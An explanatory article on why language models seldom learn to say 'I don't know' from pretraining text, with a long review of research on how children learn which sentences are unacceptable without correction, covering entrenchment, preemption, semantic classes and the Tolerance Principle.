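# How language models can learn to abstain when their training text almost never shows abstention

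## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and what is missing from its training text?

Abstention is declining to answer a question because one does not know the answer or because it cannot be determined. A language model usually abstains by saying "I don't know" where it would otherwise have given a wrong answer. Language models get most of their abilities from text that people chose to write, which is a poor source for learning abstention because it rarely marks what is wrong and rarely shows anyone declining to answer. Similarly, children learn which sentences are unacceptable even though adults seldom correct them.

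### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "Albert Einstein's birthday is March", it should assign most of the probability to "14". To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, the corpus. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the next token is "14" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. The penalty depends only on $p$, not on whether the sentence was true or its writer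 was sure of it.

A base model is one that has only been pretrained. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that a base model may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions on the web. Post-training is all the later training that shapes behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on a small set of example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

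The training stages differ greatly in size. The OLMo 2 model that Šekrst traced was pretrained on four trillion tokens and then underwent supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University, describes a flagship model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training" (the same prediction task on more carefully chosen text). Post-training came next, with abstention as part of one of its five reinforcement-learning targets. Models generated about ten trillion of the K2 pretraining tokens. A modern corpus is therefore no longer only text that people chose to write, and a developer who generates text can decide what goes into it.

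### Three birthdays

Birthdays make a good running example because a reader can't work one out from other facts about the person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text, while another person's may appear once, say in an obituary. To illustrate the harder cases with two of their invented names, suppose Mia Holdner's birthday, April 1, appears exactly once in the corpus, and Jago Pere's never appears.

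The example also illustrates calibration, which is agreement between stated or assigned probabilities and how often the predictions are right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on ten days is calibrated, at that level, if it rains on about seven of them. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the date it ranks most likely on each of 100 birthday questions is calibrated on those questions if about 90 of the dates are correct.

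Now take 365 strangers like Jago Pere. Ignoring leap years and seasonal differences in births, a calibrated model that had to name a date would give each date a probability of 1/365. Guess for all 365 people and about one guess will be right. The probabilities are faultless and nearly every answer is wrong. Calibration is a property of the probabilities, then, and abstention is a matter of what the model writes; having one does not bring the other. (Why pretraining leaves so much of the probability on dates, and so little on "I don't know", has a statistical explanation of its own.)

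### Abstention and its neighbors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Answering "I don't know" would have been an abstention.

A model should abstain on some questions no matter how much it knows. "When is John Smith's birthday?" can't be answered until the asker says which John Smith they mean. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight.

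A safety refusal declines a request because fulfilling it could cause harm, whether or not the model knows the answer. If someone wants Mia Holdner's birthday to get past her bank's security questions, a model that has memorized the date should still withhold it. Researchers disagree about whether safety refusals count as abstention. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) include them, along with declining for lack of knowledge and expressing uncertainty. They group the reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on safety, policy or copyright, but count replies that communicate uncertainty.

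The narrower usage is useful in practice because it separates missing knowledge from harm. One set of example refusals can serve many models, since whether a request is dangerous depends mostly on the request and its context. But models differ in what they know, so the right reply to the Holdner question can differ between two models trained on the same obituary. The separation may be less clean inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports partly shared patterns of internal activity behind abstentions over ambiguous queries, missing knowledge and harm.

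A hedge, such as "probably in August", gives an answer but weakens the commitment to it. A hedged answer can be right or wrong, but an abstention cannot be in the same way. Wording alone does not always distinguish the two. For example, in *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested fifty ways of introducing an answer, including a hedge that begins "I don't know maybe it's...".

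Unlike people, chatbots mostly can't respond to a question with silence. Someone who sees a question about Jago Pere on a forum can scroll past it, but a chatbot that is asked the question has to write something.

### Four kinds of absence

Take four sentences that occur nowhere in the corpus:

- "Einstein birthday his March in has." English does not allow it.
- "Mia Holdner's birthday cake leaned slightly toward the piano." This is good English that nobody happened to write.
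- "Jago Pere's birthday is August 21." Suppose this is false.
- "Jago Pere's birthday is November 2." Suppose this is true, and nobody ever recorded it.

An expression is unattested if it is absent from the learner's input, which does not by itself make an expression unacceptable or a statement false. For example, there are 365 possible sentences giving Jago Pere's birthday, and all of them have a count of zero in the training text, although one is true. Einstein's case is easier. Wrong dates for his birthday are also rare or missing, but the text repeatedly gives March 14 where they could have appeared, which is some reason to think they are wrong. The text never mentions Jago Pere's birthday, so there is no similar reason to rule out any date for him.

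Real corpora show this pattern. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese and tested it on real and invented historical events. Each complete sentence describing a real event appeared in the corpus at most once. However, the phrase "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", which describes a real event, appears 40 times, while a phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appears. A learner can therefore make some progress by checking whether the parts of a new sentence fit together in the usual way. This helps with grammar and well-documented generals, but not with Jago Pere, whose name fits August and November equally well.

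### Missing labels and missing abstentions

The obvious way to teach a program to tell valid statements from errors is to show it many labeled examples of both. Kalai and colleagues set up this task for comparison. Their valid examples include "I don't know Zdan's birthday", and their errors include "Greatings. How kan eye help?" and a false birthday for Jago Pere. Pretraining text has no such labels. It contains misspellings and falsehoods, but the model is trained to predict their tokens just like any others. It also contains corrections ("no, it's in March"), but these are unlabeled too, so the model has to learn from context how a correction relates to the sentence it corrects.

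The shortage of abstentions is a separate problem from false statements in the training text. If someone flagged every false sentence in the corpus, the model might get better at recognizing falsehoods, but it would still have seen very few examples of someone declining to give a date they don't know. A model trained on a corpus full of "I don't know" would learn the phrase but not when to use it.

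Abstentions are scarce in training text mostly because people who don't know an answer write nothing. Someone who doesn't know when Jago Pere's birthday is doesn't publish an article saying so. Unanswered questions on question-and-answer sites give a rough idea of how often this happens. On Ask Ubuntu, a help site for users of the Ubuntu operating system, 69,528 of 315,924 questions (22 percent) had no answer, according to *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022), which gives about 14 percent for Python questions on Stack Overflow. *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Question-Answering Process on Developer Forums* (2019) reports higher shares on three company-run forums. Its text puts the unanswered share above half on each forum, but the counts in its table work out to between 43 and 48 percent. Some questions go unanswered because they are badly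 put or because the right person never sees them. But when a question goes unanswered because nobody knows the answer, there is no written "I don't know" for a model to train on.

People sometimes admit ignorance when asked directly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), crowd workers answered an automated system's questions about products. They were right 73.1 percent of the time, wrong 17.3 percent of the time, and said they were not sure the other 9.6 percent. A corpus of such exchanges would contain plenty of abstentions, but forum posts and encyclopedia articles come from people who volunteered to write.

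### Counting "I don't know"

There seems to be no good published count of how often abstention appears in web text. Wen and colleagues listed how abstention is distributed in pretraining corpora as something researchers had yet to investigate. Counts do exist for related expressions.

The most useful evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who searched the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a widely used pretraining corpus. They counted uses of five hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be", and seven expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "I know", but they did not count "I don't know".

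| Occurrences per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hedges | 222 | 436 |
| of which "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| Seven expressions of certainty | 280 | 104 |
| of which "I know" | 245 | 69 |

People who answer questions hedge fairly often, using one of these five phrases about once every 2,300 words. Zhou and colleagues also concluded that expressions of certainty are more common in questions than in answers, but the difference comes entirely from "I know". Without that phrase, the rates are nearly identical, at about 34 or 35 per million words in both. The hedges do not always signal doubt. In a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, as in "I think this should work for you".

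*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) compared news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers, and found that the mix of uncertainty words and the percentages people cite also varied by genre. A figure for Stack Exchange, where nearly everyone is trying to fix something, should not be used to represent the whole web.

Šekrst counted the stock phrase "as an AI language model" and found it 0 times in the Pile, 0.28 times per billion tokens in the newer corpus Dolma, and 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues used for fine-tuning. The claim that pretraining text rarely shows abstention is plausible, and the unanswered questions support it, but nobody appears to have tested it with a similar count of "I don't know" as a reply to a question.

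### Whose ignorance?

Even if the training text contained many examples of "I don't know", they would show what their writers didn't know, which differs from what the model can't answer. Someone on a forum may write "I don't know when Einstein's birthday is", but a model trained on that post has also seen the date in many other documents. If it copied the post, it would abstain on a question it can answer. Conversely, the author of the obituary was certain of Mia Holdner's birthday, but a model that saw the obituary once may fail to reproduce the date. Obscure facts are hard for both people and models, so human admissions of ignorance give some information about where a model is likely to fail. They are a rough guide at best, because the writers haven't read the model's training text.

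Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in Classical Chinese texts, where officials often open a reply to the ruler with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently and at length. The model learned this courtesy, and such phrases appeared in 8.3 percent of its outputs on familiar questions and 3.5 percent on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a reader would want. Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

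Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven older base models. Four English models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family used uncertain language about 4 percent of the time, with no significant difference between known and unknown topics. Given the opening "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest of them continued with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia and web text, almost never hedged. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing habits in the training text determine how often a model hedges, and that saying "I don't know" at the right moment requires explicit training. The conclusion fits their results, but the evidence is limited because they searched for keywords, used only a few dozen questions for the English and Japanese models, and tested nothing larger than 1.56 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a current flagship model.

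## How do children learn what not to say when they are rarely corrected?

Adults mostly speak their own language correctly, so a child hears plenty of examples of what to say but almost none labeled as what not to say. A language model reading a corpus is in a similar position. Children still learn what not to say, and linguists and psychologists have argued for more than forty years about how. In several of the proposed explanations, children take the absence of a sentence as evidence that it is unacceptable.

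### Baker's paradox

The linguist C. L. Baker set out the puzzle in 1979. English has two ways to describe a transfer, and many verbs fit both:

- "Ann gave the books to the library."
- "Ann gave the library the books."

A child who hears "give", "show", "send" and "tell" in both frames could reasonably conclude that any verb in the first frame can also go in the second. English speakers do extend the pattern to new verbs. When "email" became a verb, people said "email me the address" without first hearing others say it. But extending the pattern to "Ann donated the books to the library" produces "Ann donated the library the books", which most speakers reject.

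Sentences about causes raise the same problem. English allows both "The water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water", but "The baby laughed" has no matching causal form. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) uses "Mom laughed the baby" as its example of overgeneralization, which means extending a pattern to a case that does not allow it.

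Children do make these errors. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) lists recorded examples with the child's age, including "they just cough me" (two years and eight months), "Don't giggle me" (three years), "I said her no" (three years and one month) and "Do you want to see us disappear our heads?" (six years). Adults don't talk this way, so the children must have built the sentences from a pattern.

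A child who has adopted the broad rule that every such verb fits both frames will never hear an adult sentence that contradicts it. "Ann donated the books to the library" fits the broad rule, but it also fits a narrower rule that makes an exception of "donate". More correct sentences will also fit both rules, so correct examples seem able to broaden a child's rule but not narrow it. Gold's theorem of 1967 is the best-known formal result about this difficulty. Adults could tell the child that "donate" doesn't work that way, but they seldom do, and the errors stop anyway.

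The paradox holds even if a child never makes a given error. Ambridge and colleagues point out that a child who never says "Daddy giggled the baby" still has to learn that it is ungrammatical and that "Mummy moved the car" is fine, and may have heard neither sentence.

Steven Pinker later described the puzzle as a conflict between three claims: children generalize productively, the exceptions are arbitrary, and nobody corrects the errors. If all three were true, children should never reach the adult language, so at least one must be false. Baker rejected the first, proposing that children have no general rule relating "give the books to the library" to "give the library the books", and instead learn which frames each verb allows. But children make errors like "I said her no", which they wouldn't if they learned this way. Gropen, Pinker and colleagues also showed in 1989 that children will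 use an invented verb in the "give the library the books" frame after hearing it only in the "give the books to the library" frame. Most later work therefore accepts that children generalize and questions the other two claims.

### How much do adults correct?

Direct negative evidence is explicit information that a particular expression or answer is wrong. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for it in recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They compared how parents responded to well-formed and badly formed sentences, and found that approval depended on whether the sentence was true, not on its grammar. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother answered "That's right". When a child said in a grammatical sentence that Walt Disney's program aired on Tuesday, the mother disagreed because it aired on another day. Brown and two other colleagues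 found it odd that children raised this way become adults who speak grammatically but are not notably truthful.

So these children did receive direct negative evidence, but mostly about facts. If a child gives the wrong date for Grandma's birthday, someone will probably correct them. A model in pretraining gets no such correction, since it isn't talking to anyone.

Even explicit correction of grammar can fail. The psychologist David McNeill recorded an exchange in which a child said "Nobody don't like me" and the mother corrected it to "Nobody likes me". After several repetitions, the child said "Nobody don't likes me", having noticed the "s" in the mother's version but not the missing "don't".

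Later researchers looked for subtler feedback. For instance, parents might rephrase faulty sentences more often than good ones, which would give the child a statistical hint. Marcus (1993) argued in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that this hint is too weak to matter. He calculated that a child would have to repeat the same sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

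An example with invented numbers shows why the requirement is so large. Suppose a parent rephrases 20 percent of a child's faulty sentences and 12 percent of the good ones. Each rephrasing multiplies the odds that the sentence is faulty by 20/12, or about 1.7. Each reply without a rephrasing multiplies them by 80/88, or about 0.9, and four out of five faulty sentences get that kind of reply. On average, the child would have to say the same faulty sentence about 115 times to move the odds from even to 20 to 1.

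Marcus also objected that no form of feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, although all normally developing children learn the language. He added that some of the apparent feedback may come from how researchers sort the replies. Parents' speech is nearly all grammatical, so when a parent repeats a child's sentence exactly, the sentence was probably grammatical. Exact repetition will therefore follow grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, even if the parent doesn't intend to signal anything.

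The most direct reply is *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003), which studied recordings of five children between two and four years old, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often check what a child means by saying it back in the conventional form. The adults in the recordings reformulated erroneous sentences in this way significantly more often than they repeated error-free ones. They did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax, and more often with younger children. Chouinard and Clark argue that a child can learn a lot from one such reply, because the child knows what they meant, hears an adult say it differently, and can find the error by comparing the two. If so, Marcus's figure of 85 repetitions doesn't apply, since it assumes a child who only counts types of reply and ignores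 their content.

The children seemed to notice when adults rephrased their errors. They repeated the corrected part, acknowledged it with a "yeah" or "uh-huh", took up new information from it, and objected when the adult had misunderstood them. But Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) stressed that correction can help only if children apply it to their grammar, and saw no evidence that such rephrasings made children give up their errors. A child might hear "Yes, she made you laugh" as another way of saying "she laughed me" and still consider both acceptable.

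Five children are also too few to answer Marcus's point about universality. Even with better data, reformulation would have a limit, because an adult can only reformulate what a child has said. Karin Stromswold described a boy who could not speak, and so never made an error for anyone to correct, but who could still understand complicated grammar. English-speaking adults reject "An hour was lasted by the film", though very few of them can ever have said it to a parent. Correction probably speeds up learning for some errors in some families, but children must learn most of what not to say in some other way.

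### Meaning as a guide

Pinker's own solution, published in 1989, was that the exceptions follow from meaning. Verbs fall into narrow classes by meaning, and each class as a whole either allows a pattern or doesn't. "Throw" and "toss" describe setting an object moving in an instant, and both fit the pattern in "threw Lisa the box". "Carry" and "haul" describe moving along with the object, and "carried Lisa the box" sounds wrong to many speakers. "Laugh" and "giggle" describe half-voluntary expressions of emotion, whose cause lies largely inside the person, so "laughed her" can't mean "made her laugh" in the way that "rolled the ball" can mean "made the ball roll".

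On this account, a child who knows what "giggle" means and which class it belongs to can reject "giggled the baby" without ever having heard "giggle" in an informative sentence. Errors come partly from getting a verb's meaning wrong. Ambridge and colleagues list a five-year-old's "Can I fill some salt into the bear?" (the bear was a salt shaker). "Fill" describes the container's final state, but a child who thinks it describes the pouring will treat it like "pour". The error should disappear once the child works out the meaning.

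"Donate" is hard to explain by meaning alone, because donating is a kind of giving. Pinker answered that sound matters too. Short native words such as "give" and "tell" fit the frame of "gave the library the books", while longer words of Latin origin such as "donate" and "explain" generally don't. A critic can point to "assign me a seat" and "guarantee me a job", whose verbs also came from Latin or French. Pinker replied that these verbs belong to a class about future possession, which is exempt from the restriction on sound. He may well be right, but each added class brings back some of the arbitrariness the theory was meant to remove. The child also has to find out which classes count, and hearing "throw" and "toss" in a frame does not by itself show that "carry" doesn't fit it.

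### Evidence from what never turns up

In the other main approach, researchers accept that some exceptions are arbitrary and look for information about them in the ordinary speech that children hear. Indirect negative evidence is the absence of an expression where the learner expected it, which the learner takes as a sign that the expression is wrong. Ramscar and colleagues (2013) compare it to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark reveals that it knew the intruder. Researchers have developed two competing hypotheses about what leads a child to expect a form.

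Entrenchment, which Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks proposed in 1995, is the hypothesis that each time children hear a word in a familiar use, they become less likely to accept uses they haven't heard. A child who has heard "laugh" thousands of times, but never in "laughed the baby", can infer that the phrase isn't possible, because otherwise it would have turned up by now. *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations* describes this as a kind of Bayesian inference from absence. But the child doesn't need to reason it out. Any learner that strengthens the link between "laugh" and the sentence patterns it occurs in may weaken its link to other patterns as a side effect.

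Preemption is the hypothesis that children learn to avoid a form they have never heard by hearing another form with the same meaning where the first could have appeared. "Mom made the baby laugh" is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby" because the speaker chose it to convey the same meaning, whereas "The baby laughed" is not evidence because it reports a different event. The idea began with single words, as when children who coin "driller" or "unappear" eventually drop them in favor of "drill" and "disappear". Adele Goldberg has developed it most fully for sentences.

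Seeing March 14 repeatedly counts against other dates for Einstein's birthday in much the same way, but no repeated date does this for Jago Pere's. In principle, "I don't know" could be the competing form if a learner often saw it in reply to questions about obscure people, where a guess could have appeared. The comparison is loose, since "I don't know" doesn't mean the same as a date. But it suggests why a shortage of written abstentions matters, since without them the learner sees nothing that counts against a guess.

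Ramscar and colleagues give a more mechanical account of how competition could work, using plurals. A child who sees several mice may expect to hear "mouses". When an adult says "mice", the mismatch weakens that expectation. Their model led to the surprising prediction that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" would increase errors like "mouses" early in learning and reduce them later. As predicted, four-year-olds made more of these errors after a memory task involving objects with regular plurals, and six-year-olds made fewer.

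Entrenchment seems to make speakers too conservative, because people do use very common verbs in new ways. Its defenders can reply that the evidence is a matter of degree and can be outweighed by a strong need to express something. For preemption, the competing forms may be too rare. Ambridge and colleagues found that sentences like "Daddy made the baby giggle" make up about 0.4 percent of speech to children. Passives, which are supposed to block errors such as "The book lost", account for 2.2 percent. The competing form for "An hour was lasted by the film" is "The film lasted an hour", which is presumably less common than active sentences with "push", a verb that works easily in the passive.

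Goldberg answers the objection about rarity by arguing that a learner should consider, instead of raw counts, what speakers say when they want to describe someone causing laughter. If speakers choose "made her laugh" every time, a modest number of occasions could be fairly convincing, however rare such occasions are in speech as a whole.

### Counting the exceptions

Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle moves the question from the single verb to the rule. A child should adopt a rule that could apply to $N$ words if the number of exceptions, $e$, is small enough:

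$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

For $N = 100$, $\ln N$ is about 4.6, so the threshold is 21.7 and a rule covering 100 words can have at most 21 exceptions. For rules like the one behind "gave the library the books", a word counts as an exception until the child has heard it used in that pattern.

The threshold comes from an assumption about processing time. A speaker who has a rule with $e$ exceptions first checks a word against the exceptions, most frequent first, and then applies the rule if none match, so a regular word takes $e$ steps. Without a rule, the speaker would have to store all $N$ words in one list. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common word is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on), searching that list takes about $N/\ln N$ steps on average. With 100 words, a more exact sum gives an average of 19.3 steps for the full list, 17.8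 for a rule with 21 exceptions and about 23 for a rule with 30, so the rule saves time with 21 exceptions but not with 30.

This offers an explanation for why children first make errors and then stop. For example, a young child might know ten verbs of transfer and have heard six of them in the "gave the library the books" frame. The threshold for ten verbs is 4.3, so the child can tolerate the four not heard in the frame and extends the pattern to everything, including "I said her no". Later the same child knows 100 such verbs and has heard 60 of them in that frame. The proportion is the same, but the 40 verbs not heard in it far exceed the threshold of 21, so the child abandons the rule. The child can then keep a list of the verbs that fit, or divide the verbs into smaller groups by meaning and repeat the calculation for each group.

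Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the threshold in 2016 by teaching children an invented language with nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. When five nouns took the regular plural and four were exceptions, children applied the regular plural to new nouns. When three were regular and six were exceptions, they mostly did not.

Critics object that the result depends on which words a researcher includes in $N$, and that a researcher who can regroup the words freely can often find a group that gives the right answer. Yang replies that children also regroup the words, but in a definite order, starting with the broadest group and dividing it only when the rule fails. Another objection is that the principle either accepts or rejects a rule, while people's ratings of bad sentences vary by degree. Graded ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because people also rate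 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though oddness doesn't come in degrees.

### What the accounts predict

The four accounts differ most clearly when the verb is very common, when it is rare, or when English has no other ready way to say what the speaker means.

| | Frequent verb | Rare verb | Verb with no competing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic classes | Acceptability depends on meaning | Same as a frequent verb of the same class | Still depends on meaning |
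| Entrenchment | Strong resistance to new uses | Weak resistance | Resistance grows with total frequency |
| Preemption | Strong resistance if the competing form is also frequent | Weak resistance | No resistance from this source |
| Tolerance Principle | Depends on whether the rule survives for the group | Same as a frequent verb in the same group | Same again |

Experimenters have mostly tested the first three rows. In an early and influential study published in 1999, Brooks and Michael Tomasello taught invented verbs to children of about two and a half, four and a half, and six or seven. A child might learn "tam" from sentences like "The ball is tamming". Some children also heard a way to express the cause, "making the ball tam". The experimenters then asked questions designed to draw out "It's tamming the ball". From four and a half on, children made this extension less often if they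 had heard the alternative, or if the verb's meaning put it in one of Pinker's resistant classes. The youngest children showed neither effect, although children of that age already make errors like "they just cough me", so whatever stops these errors seems to develop after the errors begin.

In a companion study from the same year, Brooks, Tomasello and two colleagues used pairs of real verbs, one common and learned early, the other less common: "come" and "arrive", "take" and "remove", "hit" and "strike", "disappear" and "vanish". Children from about three and a half to eight were harder to lead into errors with the common verb of each pair, so they said "I arrived it" more readily than "I comed it". Entrenchment predicts this difference, and semantic class can't explain it if both verbs belong to the same class.

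Ambridge, Pine and colleagues tested meaning and frequency together in 2008. Children aged five to six and nine to ten, and adults, rated sentences on a five-point scale. The verbs came from three of Pinker's classes, each with a frequent verb, a rare verb and an invented verb. The frequent and rare pairs were "fall" and "tumble", "disappear" and "vanish", and "laugh" and "giggle". At every age, participants preferred the correct sentence over the error most strongly for the frequent verb, less for the rare one and least for the invented one. Meaning also mattered, since even with invented verbs, older participants rejected errors most firmly in the laughing class, where an outside cause is least direct. Nobody had heard the invented verbs before the experiment, so this effect can't come from past exposure to them. The study supports both Pinker's account and entrenchment, but it didn't measure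 preemption separately, and frequent verbs usually have frequent competing forms.

Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg tested preemption in 2011 with adjectives such as "asleep" and "afloat", which sound odd before a noun ("the asleep boy"). Adults watched animals move across a screen and said which one had moved. They avoided "the asleep cow" and said things like "the cow that's asleep". They also avoided putting invented adjectives of the same shape, such as "ablim", before a noun, but less strongly. In a second experiment, participants first heard a few of the invented words in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim moved to the star". They then avoided "the ablim hamster" about as much as "the asleep cow", and they also avoided putting other invented words of the same type before a noun.

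A third experiment tested whether participants would discount uninformative evidence. They heard "The hamster that's ablim and proud of itself moved to the star". English doesn't allow "the proud of itself hamster", so the speaker would have needed this wording whether or not "ablim" could go before the noun. Participants discounted the sentence, so they appear to have treated a competing form as evidence only when the speaker had a real choice.

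Yang objected that children rarely hear enough of the relevant sentences, and that many ordinary adjectives also never appear before a noun in speech to children, so a learner who relied on absence would wrongly rule those out too. Yang proposed instead that "asleep" behaves like location phrases such as "at home", which also can't go before a noun, and that a child could notice the similarity from other sentences. This explains why the restriction covers a whole group of words. It less easily explains the third experiment, where the same invented words, in the same position, had different effects depending on why the speaker had put them there.

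For verbs with no competing form, the best evidence comes from Robenalt and Goldberg (2015). They first asked people whether novel sentences had an obvious better phrasing, then had other people rate the sentences with common and rare verbs. "The magician disappeared the rabbit" has a better phrasing, "made the rabbit disappear", and people preferred the rarer verb, "vanished the rabbit". "The lifeguard swam the children to shore" has no obvious alternative using the same verb, and people rated "swam" as highly as the rarer "backstroked". Verb frequency mattered only where a competing phrasing existed, as preemption predicts, whereas entrenchment predicts a frequency effect in both cases.

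### Why entrenchment and preemption are hard to separate

In most studies of real verbs, the two hypotheses can't be told apart so cleanly. "She made me laugh" is a preempting use of "laugh", and it is also a use of "laugh". Every preempting use therefore counts toward entrenchment too, while "She laughed" counts only toward entrenchment. Verbs that people use a lot also tend to be common in every frame. Wang and colleagues counted both in about 26 million words of recorded conversation between children and caregivers:

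| Verb | All uses as a verb | Uses like "made her laugh" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 316,515 | 1,295 | 0.4% |
| sleep | 8,614 | 33 | 0.4% |
| cry | 6,166 | 49 | 0.8% |
| laugh | 1,781 | 99 | 5.6% |
| smile | 724 | 15 | 2.1% |
| sneeze | 461 | 31 | 6.7% |

Even in this small set, the rank correlation between a verb's overall count and its count of competing uses is about 0.7. Researchers need pairs of verbs on which entrenchment and preemption disagree, such as "sleep" and "laugh". "Sleep" is almost five times as common overall, so entrenchment predicts that "Mom slept the baby" should sound worse. But "laugh" has three times as many competing uses, so by raw counts preemption predicts that "Mom laughed the baby" should sound worse. There aren't many such pairs, and the verbs also differ in meaning.

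Ambridge and colleagues report correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 between the two measures in two earlier studies. When predictors overlap this much, a statistical model that includes both can't reliably separate their effects, so they analyzed each measure separately in their own 2015 study. In that study, 72 people in each of three age groups (five to six, nine to ten, and adults) rated errors with 32 verbs across several constructions. The children were helping a toy dog that was learning English and sometimes said things "a bit silly". The frequencies came from 200 million words of British television subtitles.

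The more frequent a verb was overall, the worse its errors sounded to nine- and ten-year-olds and to adults. Their ratings fell by 0.13 and 0.16 points on the five-point scale for each unit of log frequency. Five- and six-year-olds showed no such effect. The frequency of the competing form did not predict ratings at any age. Ambridge and colleagues concluded that entrenchment is the more general solution.

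The missing preemption effect may reflect the measurement more than the participants. Researchers had to classify the sentences largely by hand, so they sampled 100 uses of each verb (or all of them, if there were fewer) and scaled up. This works for common constructions but is unreliable for rare ones. For a verb with a share of 0.4 percent, such as "sleep" in the table, a sample of 100 will contain no competing uses about two times in three, and a single one would make the estimate more than double the true value. Random error of this size tends to hide a real relationship, and it affects the count of competing forms much more than the total count. Ambridge and colleagues defend the null result by arguing that the verbs covered a good range on the preemption measure and that the line relating it to the ratings was almost flat. They add that if competing forms are too rare for a study to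 detect their influence, children may not hear enough of them either.

In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the data from five papers whose results seemed to conflict. They replaced raw frequencies with measures based on the chi-square statistic, which show whether a verb appears in a construction more often than the overall frequencies of both would predict. With these measures, preemption and entrenchment each almost always predicted the ratings of errors like "She covered paint onto the wall" when tested alone. When both were in the same model, the researchers could rarely tell which was responsible.

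Entrenchment and preemption are easier to separate in errors with "un-", such as children's "unsqueeze". Entrenchment comes from hearing "squeeze", while preemption comes from hearing an unrelated verb, "release", so the two overlap little. Two reanalyzed studies and a new one with adults found independent effects of both. The meta-analysis of all the studies also found both effects reliable, and preemption appeared to grow stronger with age.

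The studies of children and "un-" roughly fit this picture, but they differ on when the effects begin. In *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, nine- and ten-year-olds rated "un-" errors lower when a competing word was common. Overall verb frequency mattered only for borderline forms such as "unbandage" and "undelete", and younger children showed neither effect. In *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization*, three- to six-year-olds completed sentences about reversed actions, and even the younger ones produced fewer "un-" forms for verbs with common synonyms. The difference could be because small children probably find judging a sentence harder than producing one.

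*The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* extended the ratings of causative errors to Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language. Frequency affected ratings at all ages in every language except K'iche', where the corpus was small and the effects were sporadic. As in English, the researchers couldn't separate entrenchment from preemption. Meaning also affected the ratings. People generally accept "Someone broke the truck" more readily than "Someone laughed the man", partly because they see breaking the truck as one event and making someone laugh as two.

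### Invented languages

An invented language removes the overlap, because the experimenter decides what each learner hears. *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, a poster by Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, describes an experiment in which 80 English-speaking adults learned such a language. Each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". Over 192 training trials, participants heard "chila" 64 times, always with "gos" and never with "kem". They heard "tombat" 64 times, always with "kem", and "coomo" 32 times with each particle.

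The two groups heard the same words equally often, and only the meaning of "kem" differed. In the preemption group, "gos" and "kem" meant nearly the same, like "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop", so whenever Freddie said "chila gos", he could have said "chila kem" instead. In the entrenchment group, "kem" described an event without an agent, like "the ball dropped", so "chila gos" showed only that "chila" was a familiar verb. Participants then rated "chila kem" and "panjol kem", where "panjol" was a new verb. If the training had taught them to avoid "chila kem", they should have rated it lower than "panjol kem".

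The preemption group did, with a Bayes factor of 139, meaning the data were 139 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. In the entrenchment group, the Bayes factor was 0.09, which favors no effect by about 11 to 1. Those participants seem to have assumed they just hadn't heard "chila kem" yet.

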